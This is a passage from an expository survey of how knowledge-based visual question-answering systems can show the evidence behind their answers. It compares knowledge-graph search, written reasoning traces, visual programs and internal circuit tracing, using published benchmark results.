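The linked entity is lost next. The word "giraffe" in PICa's caption does not point to any particular node. KAT retrieves up to 40 nodes without selecting one, and a model that works from image embeddings need not produce a label at all. When such a model gives a wrong answer, it is therefore unclear whether it failed to recognise something or failed to recall the fact. With Ahab, an inspector could check the link, but Ma and colleagues had to run more tests on VC-VQA to find out. Some of its questions require a model to identify a person or thing in the picture and then recall a fact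 about it. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.2% unaided and 88.4% when the researchers supplied the names. In most of the cases where the names corrected the answer, the model could evidently recall the fact but had not identified its subject.

The three designs also don't identify which facts led to the answer. A graph system prints the triples that satisfied its query, while KAT prints candidate facts, some of which may have had no effect on the answer. The other two designs print no facts.

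The order of the steps is also lost. Ahab's path ran from each animal to the category they shared. A neural network's layers run in a fixed sequence, but they do not correspond to the steps of an argument. Each layer updates the embeddings for the whole input, so the network may be identifying the animal and retrieving its diet at the same time. Researchers can look for such steps by tracing the network's internal activity, but the system does not record them as it runs.

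### Why nobody can read off a witness

A database can identify a witness for an answer because it keeps the query and the facts apart. Anyone can run the same query on part of the data and see whether the answer survives. A language model's answer has a different form:

answer = f(x, θ)

Here x is the whole input and θ is all the weights. θ has no separate item for "giraffes eat plants". GPT-3 uses nearly all its weights for every question, and the ones that help it recall what giraffes eat also help it with other things. Removing some of these weights changes both how the model processes the question and what it can recall, like rewriting a query and deleting data at the same time.

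PICa's input also mixes facts with solved examples, which affect the answers even though they come from other photographs and so are not evidence about the one in question. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing these examples. Accuracy was 45.8% when the examples' questions resembled the new one and 40.1% when the examples were as different as possible.

Researchers could still look for a sufficient set by experiment. With KAT, they could remove retrieved entries, run the system again and keep the smallest group that left the answer unchanged. That group might be empty, because GPT-3's output or T5's own weights were enough. It might also stop being sufficient when other entries were put back, because an extra entry can change a neural network's answer. In a query that depends only on facts that are present, extra facts can add answers but never remove one. Finding every sufficient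 group would require testing all 2⁴⁰ subsets of the 40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. Even then, the results would describe how KAT behaves with entries removed, which may differ from what it did on the original run.

### Reasons that come after the answer

PICa and KAT can both produce a reason in words, but GPT-3 writes it only after giving an answer. In one example, GPT-3 answered that trains were invented in 1804. Yang and colleagues then gave it the question, that answer and the words "This is because", and it continued that the first steam-powered locomotive dated from 1804. The reason is relevant and plausible, but it cannot have helped to produce the answer, because GPT-3 had already given it. The text may name the fact that GPT-3 relied on, but the procedure does not ensure this. Yang and colleagues used this method because they could not access the model's internals.

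KAT collects its "supporting evidence" with the same three words, "This is because". GPT-3 first uses the caption to give a tentative answer. KAT then builds a second prompt from the question, the tentative answer and those three words, but not the caption. In Gui and colleagues' example, the question is "What is the shape?" and the tentative answer is "circle". GPT-3 wrote that the circle is the only shape with no corners. This is false, since an oval has none either, and it has nothing to do with the photograph. For the giraffe question, the second prompt would not contain the word "giraffe" unless the tentative answer did.

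The order matters most when the tentative answer is wrong. The prompt presupposes that answer, so if GPT-3 had generated the answer that both animals eat meat, KAT would prompt it to explain why they do. T5 would then receive both the wrong answer and an argument for it, so the same mistake could affect T5's output through both inputs.

However, PICa generates its reason last, so the reason affects nothing, while KAT gives its reason to T5 before T5 answers. KAT's reason may therefore influence the final answer, even though it cannot explain GPT-3's tentative one. The published comparisons do not show how much the reason contributes, because Gui and colleagues removed it together with the tentative answer. A better test would keep the tentative answer, replace the reason with an argument for a different answer, and check whether T5's answer changed.

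When a model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons can affect the answer, because each new word depends on the text before it. We need experiments to find out whether they do.

### When several models work in a chain

KAT's final answer depends on a captioner, an image encoder, GPT-3 and T5. To explain it fully, someone would need a correct account of each. As an illustration, take a simpler chain in which one model describes the picture, a second selects facts and a third answers. Suppose that the account of each stage is correct 90% of the time, and that errors at one stage are independent of errors at the others. The chance that the whole account is correct is:

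0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 27 answers in 100 would come with an account that was wrong somewhere, although each stage looked reliable when tested alone. This figure assumes that errors at the three stages are independent. The whole account could be correct as much as 90% of the time if the same difficult photographs caused the errors at every stage, but only 70% of the time if the errors never coincided.

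Real chains can be much longer. In Liu and colleagues' system, three tools describe the photograph and a fourth retrieves passages. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, then does eight jobs, including selecting details, adding knowledge from its own weights and working out how things are related. A smaller model gives the answer. If each of these 13 stages had an independent 90% chance of a correct account, the whole account would be correct about 25% of the time.

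This system also shows how a chain can produce something that looks like a graph path. DeepSeek-V3 writes its findings as triples, and the smaller model answers from those. For the giraffe photograph, they might include (giraffe, eats, leaves), though that triple isn't stored in a graph. DeepSeek-V3 derives some triples from the photograph's description and the retrieved passages and others from what it recalls, and the system merges the two groups before answering. The last stage, which rewrites the material as triples, raised accuracy on OK-VQA from 51.2% to 52.1%. It also makes the material easier to read, but a reader who doubts a triple cannot tell from its form whether there is a passage to check.

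Wen and colleagues object to multi-stage systems partly because mistakes in recognition or retrieval carry forward and make failures hard to attribute. A single network avoids the hand-offs between stages, but an inspector can no longer check them for mistakes. If PICa's captioner had called the giraffes "two horses", anyone reading the prompt would see why the answer was wrong, whereas an inspector would see only the wrong answer if a single network made the same mistake.

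## The case for a language model that searches a graph

A system that only queries a knowledge graph fails when the graph lacks a fact it needs, while a language model working alone leaves no path from evidence to answer that a reader can check. Some researchers therefore use the graph to supply the facts and the links between them, and the model to interpret the question, choose which links to follow and write the answer.

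In these systems, the model reads the path found in the graph and then writes the answer itself, whereas in *MARS* the query's output is the answer. The model therefore receives the path as evidence, but that path may or may not determine the answer.

### Two searches for the same answer

Answering "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" requires two triples, one linking the Northern District to Israel and one linking Israel to its form of government. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) use this question to illustrate a method in which the model plans the whole path through the graph before anything is looked up.

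The test supplies the starting node, so the system does not have to find it. The model then proposes up to three relation paths, which are sequences of relations with no entities in them. For this question, one of them is in effect:

first-level division of → form of government

So far the model has made every choice, and the graph may contain no such path. A search program then starts at the Northern District and follows those relations through Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples. The model has no say in this step. The graph alone determines the result:

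Northern District → Israel → Parliamentary system

Finally, the model reads the question along with every path the search found, and writes an answer and an explanation. Luo and colleagues express the method as a sum over possible plans:

P(answer | question, graph) = Σ P(answer | question, plan, graph) × P(plan | question)

The language model supplies both probabilities on the right. The graph affects the answer only through the paths it adds to the model's input.

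A language model must learn which relations Freebase contains, so Luo and colleagues trained one on the shortest paths between the entity in each training question and the known answer. Some of those paths may reach the right answer by an irrelevant route, so the training rewards paths that lead to the answer whether or not they justify it.

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model consult the graph before each move. For the same question, the model would start from "Northern District". A fixed query would list every relation attached to that node, and the model would keep the three that looked most useful. A second fixed query would fetch the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model would again keep the best three. The model would then judge whether it had enough information to answer. The link to Israel is not enough, so the cycle would repeat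 from there and should find the form of government. With three options kept at each stage and a limit of three hops, one question can take up to 22 calls to the model.

The model in Think-on-Graph chooses from relations listed by the graph, so it can't choose one that doesn't exist, as the model in Reasoning on Graphs can. It can still discard the relation that leads to the answer. To test how much these choices matter, Sun and colleagues had BM25, a standard word-matching tool, do the pruning instead of the model. Accuracy on WebQSP, a set of questions about Freebase facts, fell from 76.2% to 58.7%. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also reports that a model choosing its own moves did better on most datasets than automatic exploration of the graph, although models often failed to combine triples from separate branches.

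The best argument for these systems is that a user can find and fix a bad fact. When Sun and colleagues asked for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, Think-on-Graph answered "Bright House Field". The printed path led to a triple with an outdated name for the stadium. A user could correct that triple and ask again, whereas nobody can repair a fact in a model's weights so easily.

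### Labelling each step with its source

The path does not always contain everything the answer depends on. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is about the majority party in the country where Canberra is. The graph had no "majority party" relation for Australia, but Think-on-Graph found that Anthony Albanese was prime minister, and the model supplied his party from its own weights. If the search reaches its depth limit without finding enough, the model answers entirely from its weights. A user would want to know which parts of an answer came from the graph and which from the model.

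In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to propose relation paths, as in Reasoning on Graphs, and to put two labels on each step of its written reasoning. One label shows whether the step came from the graph or was inferred by the model, and the other shows whether it helped to reach the answer. A larger model wrote the training examples after seeing the question, the correct answer and some candidate paths, so the examples show how to justify a known answer, which may differ from how a model would find one. People who checked 150 of the examples judged 86% sound for WebQSP and 83% for CWQ, a harder set with questions of up to four hops.

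To audit the labels, the researchers sampled 300 answers that contained both graph and inferred steps. They removed the labels and asked another language model, GPT-6 Sol, whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Label on the claim | Claims | Supported by the supplied paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) |
| Inferred by the model | 814 | 212 (26.0%) |

The labels are informative, but 331 claims credited to the graph had no support in the paths, or about one per answer. If these errors were spread evenly, most answers would contain at least one wrong graph label. The audit also tests only whether a path supports a claim. The model could have produced a supported claim from its weights and attached the label afterwards, as it could have with the citation for Berlin in Wallat and colleagues' example.

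The labels did not make the system more accurate. When Wu, Cai and colleagues trained a version without them, it scored slightly higher with retrieved paths, at 88.1% against 87.1% on WebQSP and 68.1% against 65.6% on CWQ. They also found that the graph contained none of the model's three proposed paths for 11.5% of questions in WebQSP and 32.7% in CWQ, the harder set, which left the model with no graph path to work from.

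### From a photograph to a path

Ahab could link a photograph of a giraffe to the general entry for giraffes. Later systems kept a visible path but let neural networks choose it. One of these, MuKEA (2022), treated the answer as the missing end of a triple. According to *Open-Set Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering with Inference Paths* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023), this approach made the reasoning path explicit, but MuKEA could choose only from a fixed list of answers.

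Gan and colleagues' own system, GATHER, could answer with any of the 516,782 entities in ConceptNet. It matched objects in the picture and words in the question to nodes, then collected about 1,000 nearby nodes. A neural network cut these to 100, and another ranked 200 sampled paths of at most three steps. For a photograph of seagulls, the top-ranked path ran from beach to sea to seagull, and another ran from lamp to leg to seagull. In training, GATHER counted any path that ended at the right answer as good, and both of these do. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that convincing paths are still a long way off.

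Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISPATH*, object that most systems use the picture only to find a starting node and then search by text alone. Their system, VISPATH, returns to the picture at every hop. In one example, the photograph shows the Government Museum in Chandigarh, and the user wants to know which administrative body is twinned with the town where the pictured building's architect was born. VISPATH searches Wikidata5M, a graph drawn from Wikidata, and returns this path:

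Government Museum → Le Corbusier → La Chaux-de-Fonds → Frameries

To find the museum, a language model reduces the question's description of what is pictured to a single noun, "building". A vision-language model receives only the photograph and that noun, so that the question's other clues can't bias what it recognises. The vision-language model names the building, the system searches the graph for similar names, and the language model ranks the matches.

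VISPATH then checks whether each candidate has a relation that suits the question. It does this with cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two embeddings are:

score = highest similarity between the question and any relation leading out of the candidate

Another candidate replaces the first choice only if its score is more than 0.05 higher, and candidates further down the list need a slightly larger margin. For example, if the matches included both the city of Chandigarh and the museum, an "architect" relation would favour the museum. The check can correct a poor match, but it can also favour an entity because it has a useful relation, even if that entity is not the one in the picture.

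Next, the language model outlines the expected sequence of relations and predicts the number of hops. At each hop, the vision-language model uses the photograph, the question and the path so far to write a hint of three to eight words about what to look for. Wu, Li and colleagues call this hint the visual intent. From the links leading out of the current node, VISPATH keeps up to 30 whose wording is closest to the hint.

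The museum photograph is little help after the first hop because it doesn't show where Le Corbusier was born. A better case for visual intent is the paper's question "Which league does the team shown on the player's jersey belong to?" The graph may link the player to several clubs, and only the jersey shows which one matters. But under the published prompt, the model is supposed to describe a type of relation and not name an entity, so a hint such as "club" would not distinguish one club from another.

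VISPATH then prunes whole paths. It turns each path into a sentence, compares the sentence with the question, the sketch and the hint, and keeps the 30 closest paths. The language model selects at most three of these. This stage is meant to remove paths whose individual links looked reasonable but which don't answer the question as a whole.

Before answering, the vision-language model summarises the surviving paths alongside the photograph and judges whether this evidence is sufficient. The search stops if it is and the path has reached the predicted length. Otherwise the search continues, for up to three hops in total. If the evidence never seems sufficient, VISPATH picks an answer from the entities it has reached. If none looks reliable, it answers from the photograph alone.

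The researchers removed these stages one at a time and measured accuracy on VISPATH-Bench, their own set of 2,000 questions. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 56.2% without the check on the starting node's relations, to 59.0% without visual intent and to 58.5% without pruning. Removing the final evidence check lowered it only to 64.2%, so that check does little to prevent wrong answers, though it may save unnecessary searching.

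### Graphs that models build

Wikidata exists independently of the model that searches it, so a reader can look up a triple there. Other systems also use models to build the graph. *M3KG-RAG* (2025) does this to answer questions about video and sound, partly because earlier graphs of images and text mostly held single links and could not supply longer paths.

Its graph begins with captions of video and audio clips. One model adds detail to each caption from the clip's YouTube title and description, and another extracts triples from the result. Other models standardise the names of entities and attach descriptions from sources such as Wikipedia. If no description exists, a model writes one. Another model scores descriptions from 0 to 10 and sends back any below 7, up to three times.

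To answer a question about a new clip, M3KG-RAG finds stored clips with similar embeddings and collects the triples connected to them. Two models check whether the things in each triple can be seen or heard in the new clip, and a third removes triples that would not help answer the question. The remaining triples look like any other graph facts, but a triple's source may be a caption that a model rewrote.

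*HANIA* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph for every question, using only the picture and text supplied with it. A vision-language model writes a short statement of what is visible and relevant, or writes that this cannot be determined. Fixed templates turn the statement into triples, and a relation-extraction model extracts triples from the text. Each triple keeps a link to its source.

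A language model then plans whether the question needs descriptive evidence, such as colours and counts, or relational evidence, such as positions and comparisons. HANIA selects up to five items one at a time. Each time it takes the item with the highest value:

value = relevance + 0.30 × coverage + 0.20 × variety − 0.25 × repetition

An item scores higher on coverage if it addresses concepts in the question that the earlier items missed, and higher on variety if it adds a different kind of evidence. If the system finds no reliable evidence of a kind the plan requires, it inserts a marker to show the gap. A language model then chooses one of the available answers. According to reference labels, 68.6% of the items HANIA selected were relevant, and it found 62.3% of the relevant items available.

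A user can trace a triple from the text back to the original passage, but a triple from the picture links to a sentence that a model wrote about the picture. The user has to look at the picture to check that sentence.

### How much accuracy the graph adds

Each system has its own test and point of comparison, so the scores below show gains within a row but are little help in judging which system is best. DECAF, an earlier system, combined queries with answers generated by a model. VAT-KG is an earlier graph of video, sound and text.

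| System | Test | Comparison | Comparison's score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | WebQSP | DECAF | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Think-on-Graph | WebQSP | GPT-4 with written reasoning | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| KG-TRACES | WebQSP | Reasoning on Graphs, rebuilt with a similar model | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| GATHER | ConceptVQA | MAVEx | 39.4% | 24.9% |
| VISPATH | VISPATH-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 64.5% |
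| M3KG-RAG | VALOR | VAT-KG | 35.4 out of 100 | 44.9 out of 100 |
| HANIA | ScienceQA | Qwen3-VL, given the picture and text directly | 85.4% | 87.8% |

GATHER did worse than MAVEx, but it chose from about a hundred times as many answers. On 166 questions whose answers never appeared in training, GATHER ranked the correct answer in its top ten 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for MAVEx.

Several of these tests favour a system that searches a graph. WebQSP, for example, is based on Freebase. When Sun and colleagues switched Think-on-Graph from Freebase to Wikidata, with ChatGPT as the model, its score fell from 76.2% to 68.6%. ChatGPT scored 62.0% without a graph, so about half the gain depended on having the graph that matched the test. Wu, Li and colleagues generated every VISPATH-Bench question from a path in Wikidata5M, so that graph is guaranteed to contain the facts needed. VISPATH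 also beat GPT-5.4 on three tests by other researchers, by between 4.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The scoring on all four tests was lenient. It accepted an answer if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.3 to that of the correct answer, so some merely related answers may have passed.

Only part of HANIA's gain comes from its graph. It scored 86.7% without the triples, which added 1.1 points. The filter had a large effect on M3KG-RAG's score, which was graded by a language model. At the strictest filter setting tested, the score fell to 34.5, slightly below VAT-KG's.

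A graph can also make answers worse. KG-TRACES, without any medical training, averaged 0.80 out of 1 in a test on medical questions when it used no paths, and 0.75 when it retrieved paths from a medical graph. Wu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the graph was incomplete and that many of the paths did not lead to the answer.

### What the user can check

All these systems can show the user triples, and most can show a connected path. Much of the work that produced the path is harder to inspect, starting with entity recognition. When Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Northern District question, the reply was that the name did not identify a particular country and that more detail was needed. This was a reasonable reply, though they present it as a lack of knowledge. Reasoning on Graphs could answer because the test had already linked the phrase to a node in Israel.

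VISPATH has to make that link itself and often gets it wrong. In its standard configuration, it chose the correct starting node for 42.7% of the questions in ReasonVQA, another test of multi-hop questions about pictures, or 48.3% if similarly named nodes count. Its answers scored 68.0%, so on at least 19.7% of the questions it received credit for an answer after starting from the wrong node. Some wrong nodes may lead to the right answer, the marking may have been too generous, or the models may have learned the answer in training. Users can see the starting node's name, but they have to recognise the building to know whether it is correct.

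When a model prunes the paths it retrieves, its explanation leaves out the alternatives. Reasoning on Graphs retrieved two paths for a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. Both went from the championship to the St. Louis Cardinals and then followed the "arena stadium" relation, one to Busch Stadium and the other to Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium and gave that path as its reason. But the same relations also lead to Roger Dean Stadium, so the path doesn't explain why the model chose one stadium over the other.

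The same thing happened in the Chandigarh example. VISPATH kept a second path that went through the same relations but ended at Winterthur instead of Frameries. Its summary added the same visual note about modernist architecture with exposed brick and concrete to both paths, so nothing in the displayed evidence favours Frameries.

A system could print the paths it rejected, and sometimes the user would need them. On CWQ, Luo and colleagues returned every answer that the retrieved paths reached. These included 67.9% of the correct answers, but only 18.9% of the answers returned were correct. When the model selected which answers to return, 57.7% of them were correct, but they included only 58.2% of the correct answers. The selection was clearly worthwhile, even though it discarded some correct answers that the graph had supplied.

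The last hidden step is writing the answer. Luo and colleagues also tested their model with randomly chosen paths. Compared with giving it no paths, this lowered its combined score on the two measures just described from 49.7% to 35.2% on WebQSP, but raised it slightly on CWQ, from 33.8% to 37.6%. Paths evidently influence the model, but we can't tell from these averages whether a particular path produced a particular answer.

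In some cases, the retrieved triples cannot have produced the answer alone. VISPATH searches at most three hops, yet it scored 57.0% on questions built from four-hop paths. For those answers, it must have found a shorter route, drawn on information already in the models, or benefited from the lenient marking. M3KG-RAG's prompt instructs the model to treat the triples "only as optional hints" and to ignore any that conflict with the visual or audio input. This is a sensible precaution against bad triples, but it means that the model may have used none of them.

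## The case for having the model write out its steps

If a model ignores the triples it retrieves, the path from the graph may have little to do with its answer. Some researchers therefore do without the graph and have the model write out its reasoning. Language can describe things that no graph stores, such as which of two objects is nearer, and the same text can include both what the model saw and what it inferred. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) add in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that a reader can check written steps one at a time, but they warn that the model may have made up the steps afterwards to justify its answer.

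These steps can be free text, text in labelled parts, or a program. An example from OK-VQA can be used to compare them. It pairs a picture of a toy bear with the question "The real live version of this toy does what in the winter?" Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) report in *ViperGPT* that the best model that answered directly said "ski", presumably because people often ski in winter.

### Free written reasoning

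A vision-language model asked to think step by step might write: "The toy has brown fur and round ears, so it is a teddy bear. The real animal is a bear. Bears hibernate in winter. The answer is hibernate." Once it has written "bear", it can go on to what bears do. GPT-3's reasons in PICa and KAT came too late to help it this way.

Writing the steps first often improves the answer. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion weights, on five sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and logic. It averaged 43.8% when it answered directly and 65.9% when it reasoned first. Its score rose from 25.6% to 95.2% on word problems without pictures, but fell from 42.8% to 39.6% on questions about videos. The averages suggest that the written steps usually contribute to the answer, but a perturbation test would be needed to show which sentences the answer depended on.

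Stating the conclusion before the reasoning can also mislead. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *LLaVA-CoT* that vision-language models often state a conclusion too early and then try to justify it. A model that began with "This toy is probably a skier" would tend to reason from that guess.

Sometimes the reader sees only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out the step that went wrong. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) examines reasoning from eight models. The researchers could read the full text from the open-weight models, but for GPT-5 and two Gemini models they had only summaries, which they copied from the companies' chat interfaces.

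### Separating what was seen from what was inferred

LLaVA-CoT divides the text into four labelled stages: a summary of the task, a caption of the relevant parts of the picture, the reasoning and the conclusion. The user normally receives only the conclusion. Xu, Jin and colleagues trained an existing model on about 99,000 examples that GPT-4o had written in this format, and its average score on six tests rose by 5.8 percentage points. The labels also let the system redo one stage at a time. It writes several versions of a stage, and a second model scores them. If no version of the reasoning scores well enough, the system goes back and rewrites the caption, because better reasoning can't make up for a wrong caption, such as one that describes a bear as a dog.

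DRT, short for Dense Reasoning Trace, makes the division sharper and the text much shorter. For the toy, its output might look like this:

- **Seen:** plush toy, brown fur, round ears
- **Background knowledge:** bears hibernate in winter
- **Deduction:** toy → teddy bear → real version is a bear → hibernates
- **Answer:** hibernate

If the answer were wrong, a reader could see whether the written steps went wrong in the description, the background fact or the deduction, which a direct answer of "ski" would not show. However, the background fact comes from the model's weights, so the reader has no stored triple or document to check it against.

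To teach Qwen3-VL this format, Xu, Guo and colleagues first had GPT-5.1 rewrite 200,000 longer answers. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, on about 14,700 problems with reference solutions. GPT-5.1 wrote the solutions and checked them, accepting one only if its answer was right, the picture supported its visual claims and each step followed logically. Because GPT-5.1 was checking its own work, it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

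During training, another language model compared each new trace with the reference. The main reward was:

right answer: 0.9

wrong answer: 0.8 × share of reference steps matched

The system then multiplied the reward by a penalty for unsupported claims:

1 − 0.5 × share of matched steps that were unsupported

Excluding some smaller bonuses, a right answer with half its matched steps unsupported scored 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A wrong answer that matched every reference step, all with support, scored higher, at 0.8. But a right answer that matched none of the reference steps kept the full 0.9, because the penalty applied only to matched steps. The judge's published prompt contained the question, the reference and the trace but no picture, so the judge could not check whether the toy had round ears.

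The trained model averaged 67.2% on the five problem sets, 1.3 points above ordinary written reasoning, and used about 207 tokens per answer instead of 1,140. Most of the gain came from the video questions, and it did slightly worse on two of the sets. A version of Qwen3-VL built for long reasoning scored highest, at 72.2%, but used about 2,430 tokens. To test whether DRT's format mattered or only its brevity, the researchers trained two models to write short ordinary prose from the same source material. These scored 64.5% and 64.9%, so the format probably helped, though DRT's training also included a reward for following its format, which the other two lacked.

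A neatly laid out trace can still contain a false observation. In one geometry problem, a version of DRT without reinforcement learning wrote a compact trace that wrongly assumed a line was tangent to a circle. *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (2025) makes visual claims easier to check by requiring the model to mark the part of the picture that each step refers to. For the toy, the model would outline the bear, but it would have nothing to outline for "bears hibernate in winter". The paper's test deliberately leaves out reasoning that depends on outside knowledge.

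### Programs that call other models

A language model can write a program that carries out the steps instead of describing them. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 receives a question about a picture and some example programs, but not the picture itself. It writes a program from a set of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping tool and a model that answers simple visual questions. An interpreter runs the program line by line and records each step's input and output.

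ViperGPT works in a similar way but writes ordinary Python. For the toy, the program does roughly this, with the calls simplified here:

1. find "toy" → part of the picture
2. ask the vision model "What is this?" → "bear"
3. ask GPT-3 "What does a real bear do in the winter?" → "hibernate"

This is the closest written reasoning comes to a graph query, because a machine executes the steps. In free text, the model may write "bear" and still base its answer on something else in the picture. Here, GPT-3 receives only the question in step 3, so the word "bear" is its only information about the picture. A user who disagreed with step 2 could replace "bear" with "penguin" and run step 3 again. Python also does the arithmetic. When asked how many muffins each child could have, ViperGPT found eight muffins and two children and divided eight by two.

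Surís and colleagues claim that this design "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That is true of how values pass from one step to the next, but the program, like a SPARQL query, may not match the question. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of VisProg's records for each of four tasks. On a set of multi-step questions about pictures, incorrect programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of the samples. The records also helped them reword instructions that had failed. For example, changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" gave GPT-3 a clearer request. Rewording raised accuracy on image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%, but they did not test how much people could improve accuracy by rewording instructions without seeing the records.

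ViperGPT scored 51.9% on OK-VQA, between PICa and KAT, and well below later models that answer directly. *PyVision* (2025), one of its successors, gives the model more freedom by letting it write its own tools as it goes instead of choosing from a fixed set. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) turns the output of vision tools into structured text for a language model, which writes the answer. As with the paths in Think-on-Graph, a reader can inspect that text, but the model might not follow it.

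*VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) returns to the stricter arrangement. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a program for each type of visual puzzle, tests it on examples with known answers and revises it. For one type of maze, the program converts the picture into a grid and searches for the route with the fewest turns. The program's output is the answer, provided it passes checks on whether the program suits the puzzle.

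The researchers then gave the same programs to Gemini in other forms and tested them on TIR-Bench, a set of 746 visual problems:

| How the program was used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As written instructions | 69.4% |
| As a tool the model could call | 73.2% |
| Output given to the model, which wrote the answer | 75.5% |
| Output returned as the answer | 76.3% |

When Gemini received the program's output and wrote the answer itself, it changed 10 of 268 results from correct to wrong and 4 from wrong to correct. The loss is small, but it came after the program had finished, so in those cases the program no longer explained the answer. The method needs labelled examples of each type of problem, and when a program fails the checks, an ordinary model answers instead. It would be hard to prepare such a program for every question people might ask about a toy.

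### Whether modules do what their names say

The output "bear", like Ahab's labels, comes from a neural network without a reason attached, so a program only divides the problem into smaller opaque parts. This is still useful if each part does the job its name describes, but Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* that the parts do not always do those jobs.

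They studied neural module networks, an earlier design in which the modules learn together from the final answers. To check the statement "All the dogs are black" against a pair of pictures, such a network runs:

count(find[dogs]) = count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

The "find" module should select every dog, and the "filter" module should keep only the black ones. In one example, the network correctly classified the statement as false even though "find" had missed a dog. Training had rewarded the correct verdict regardless of how the modules divided the work.

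To measure the problem, experts drew the correct boxes for each step in 536 examples, and the researchers compared them with the boxes the modules chose. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen boxes that were correct) with recall (the share of correct boxes that were chosen):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect match scores 1, but the highest average possible with the available boxes was 0.89. The researchers supplied correct programs, so mistakes in translating the statements could not affect the result.

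| Version of the network | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Overlap counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Overlap counter, "find" and "filter" trained first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Overlap counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

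The most accurate version was the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could learn to find the dogs itself and rely little on the output of "find". The simplest replacement adds up the probabilities from the previous step, but it would count 20 boxes with a 5% chance each as one dog. The third version avoids this by learning to ignore unlikely and overlapping boxes, still without access to their visual features.

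Another remedy was to hide the rest of the statement from a module. In one example, "find[llamas]" selected no llamas, presumably because the module used the statement's mention of eating and searched for llamas that were eating. When it received only the word "llamas", it found them. The last remedy was to train "find" and "filter" on pictures with labelled objects before training the whole network.

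Subramanian and colleagues also tested a version that answered questions about text, with a module that could skip the other steps and extract an answer directly. Removing this module made the other modules more faithful but lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.8. In a different setup, training some modules on their own tasks improved faithfulness without lowering the score.

A low F1 score can mean that a module has taken over another's job or that it is bad at its own. The most faithful network averaged 0.71 at finding dogs but 0.05 at finding safety pins, probably because safety pins rarely appeared in training. In either case, the boxes did pass to the next step, but the trace is misleading because a reader would expect "find[dogs]" to mean all the dogs.

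VisProg and ViperGPT avoid one cause of the problem because their modules were trained separately, so a detector could not have learned to do a counter's work through joint training. But *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) again uses final answers as a training signal for systems like VisProg, which could bring the problem back if the modules themselves change. A general module can also make a program uninformative. If ViperGPT passed the whole question about the toy to its vision model, the program would have only one line, and the reader would learn nothing from it about the bear.

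### Reasoning without words

Some researchers would move the intermediate steps out of language. *LUT* (2026) argues that words may not capture fine visual details, such as exact positions or small differences between objects. For example, the phrase "round ears" describes many toys, but an embedding could represent the shape of one particular toy's ears.

Pham and Ngo (2025), in *Multimodal Chain of Continuous Thought for Latent-Space Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, describe one way to do this. Their basic method skips the word that the model would ordinarily choose at each step:

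ordinary reasoning: last embedding → word → next step

their method: last embedding → next step

The model repeats this several times before it answers. *Monet* (2025), which develops a related method, describes the gains from Pham and Ngo's approach as limited. *LanteRn* (2026) alternates between words and embeddings that represent visual information, and reports results that match or beat the compared methods on three sets of visual problems.

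If these methods become common, the reasoning steps they replace will no longer leave a written trace. *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025) criticises earlier systems for producing neither pictures nor text that a person could inspect, and, like LanteRn, keeps some written steps between the embeddings. But the written steps may not include the one that matters. For the toy, a model could write "The toy is", pass through several embeddings and then write "hibernate". The word "bear" would never appear, so anyone who wanted to know whether the model had recognised a bear would have to examine the network's internal activity.

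## The case for tracing the path inside the model

Some researchers argue that a network works through steps on the way to an answer whether or not it writes them down, and that its internal activity contains enough information to recover those steps. For example, a model may have recognised a bear even if it never writes the word "bear". These researchers propose tracing the steps with a circuit, a map of the internal activity that led to one particular answer. A circuit is based on measurements of the computation itself, unlike a citation or an explanation added after the answer. But those measurements are long lists of numbers, and people have to work out what they represent.

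### From Dallas to Austin

A graph system could complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with two triples, (Dallas, located-in, Texas) and (Texas, has-capital, Austin). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates whether a language model also identifies Texas before answering. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Haiku answered "Austin", but it might have memorised that from similar sentences in its training text.

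The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, the word "capital", saying the name of some capital, and saying "Austin". On their map, the Dallas group activated the Texas group, and Texas and "capital" together led to "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut alongside these two steps.

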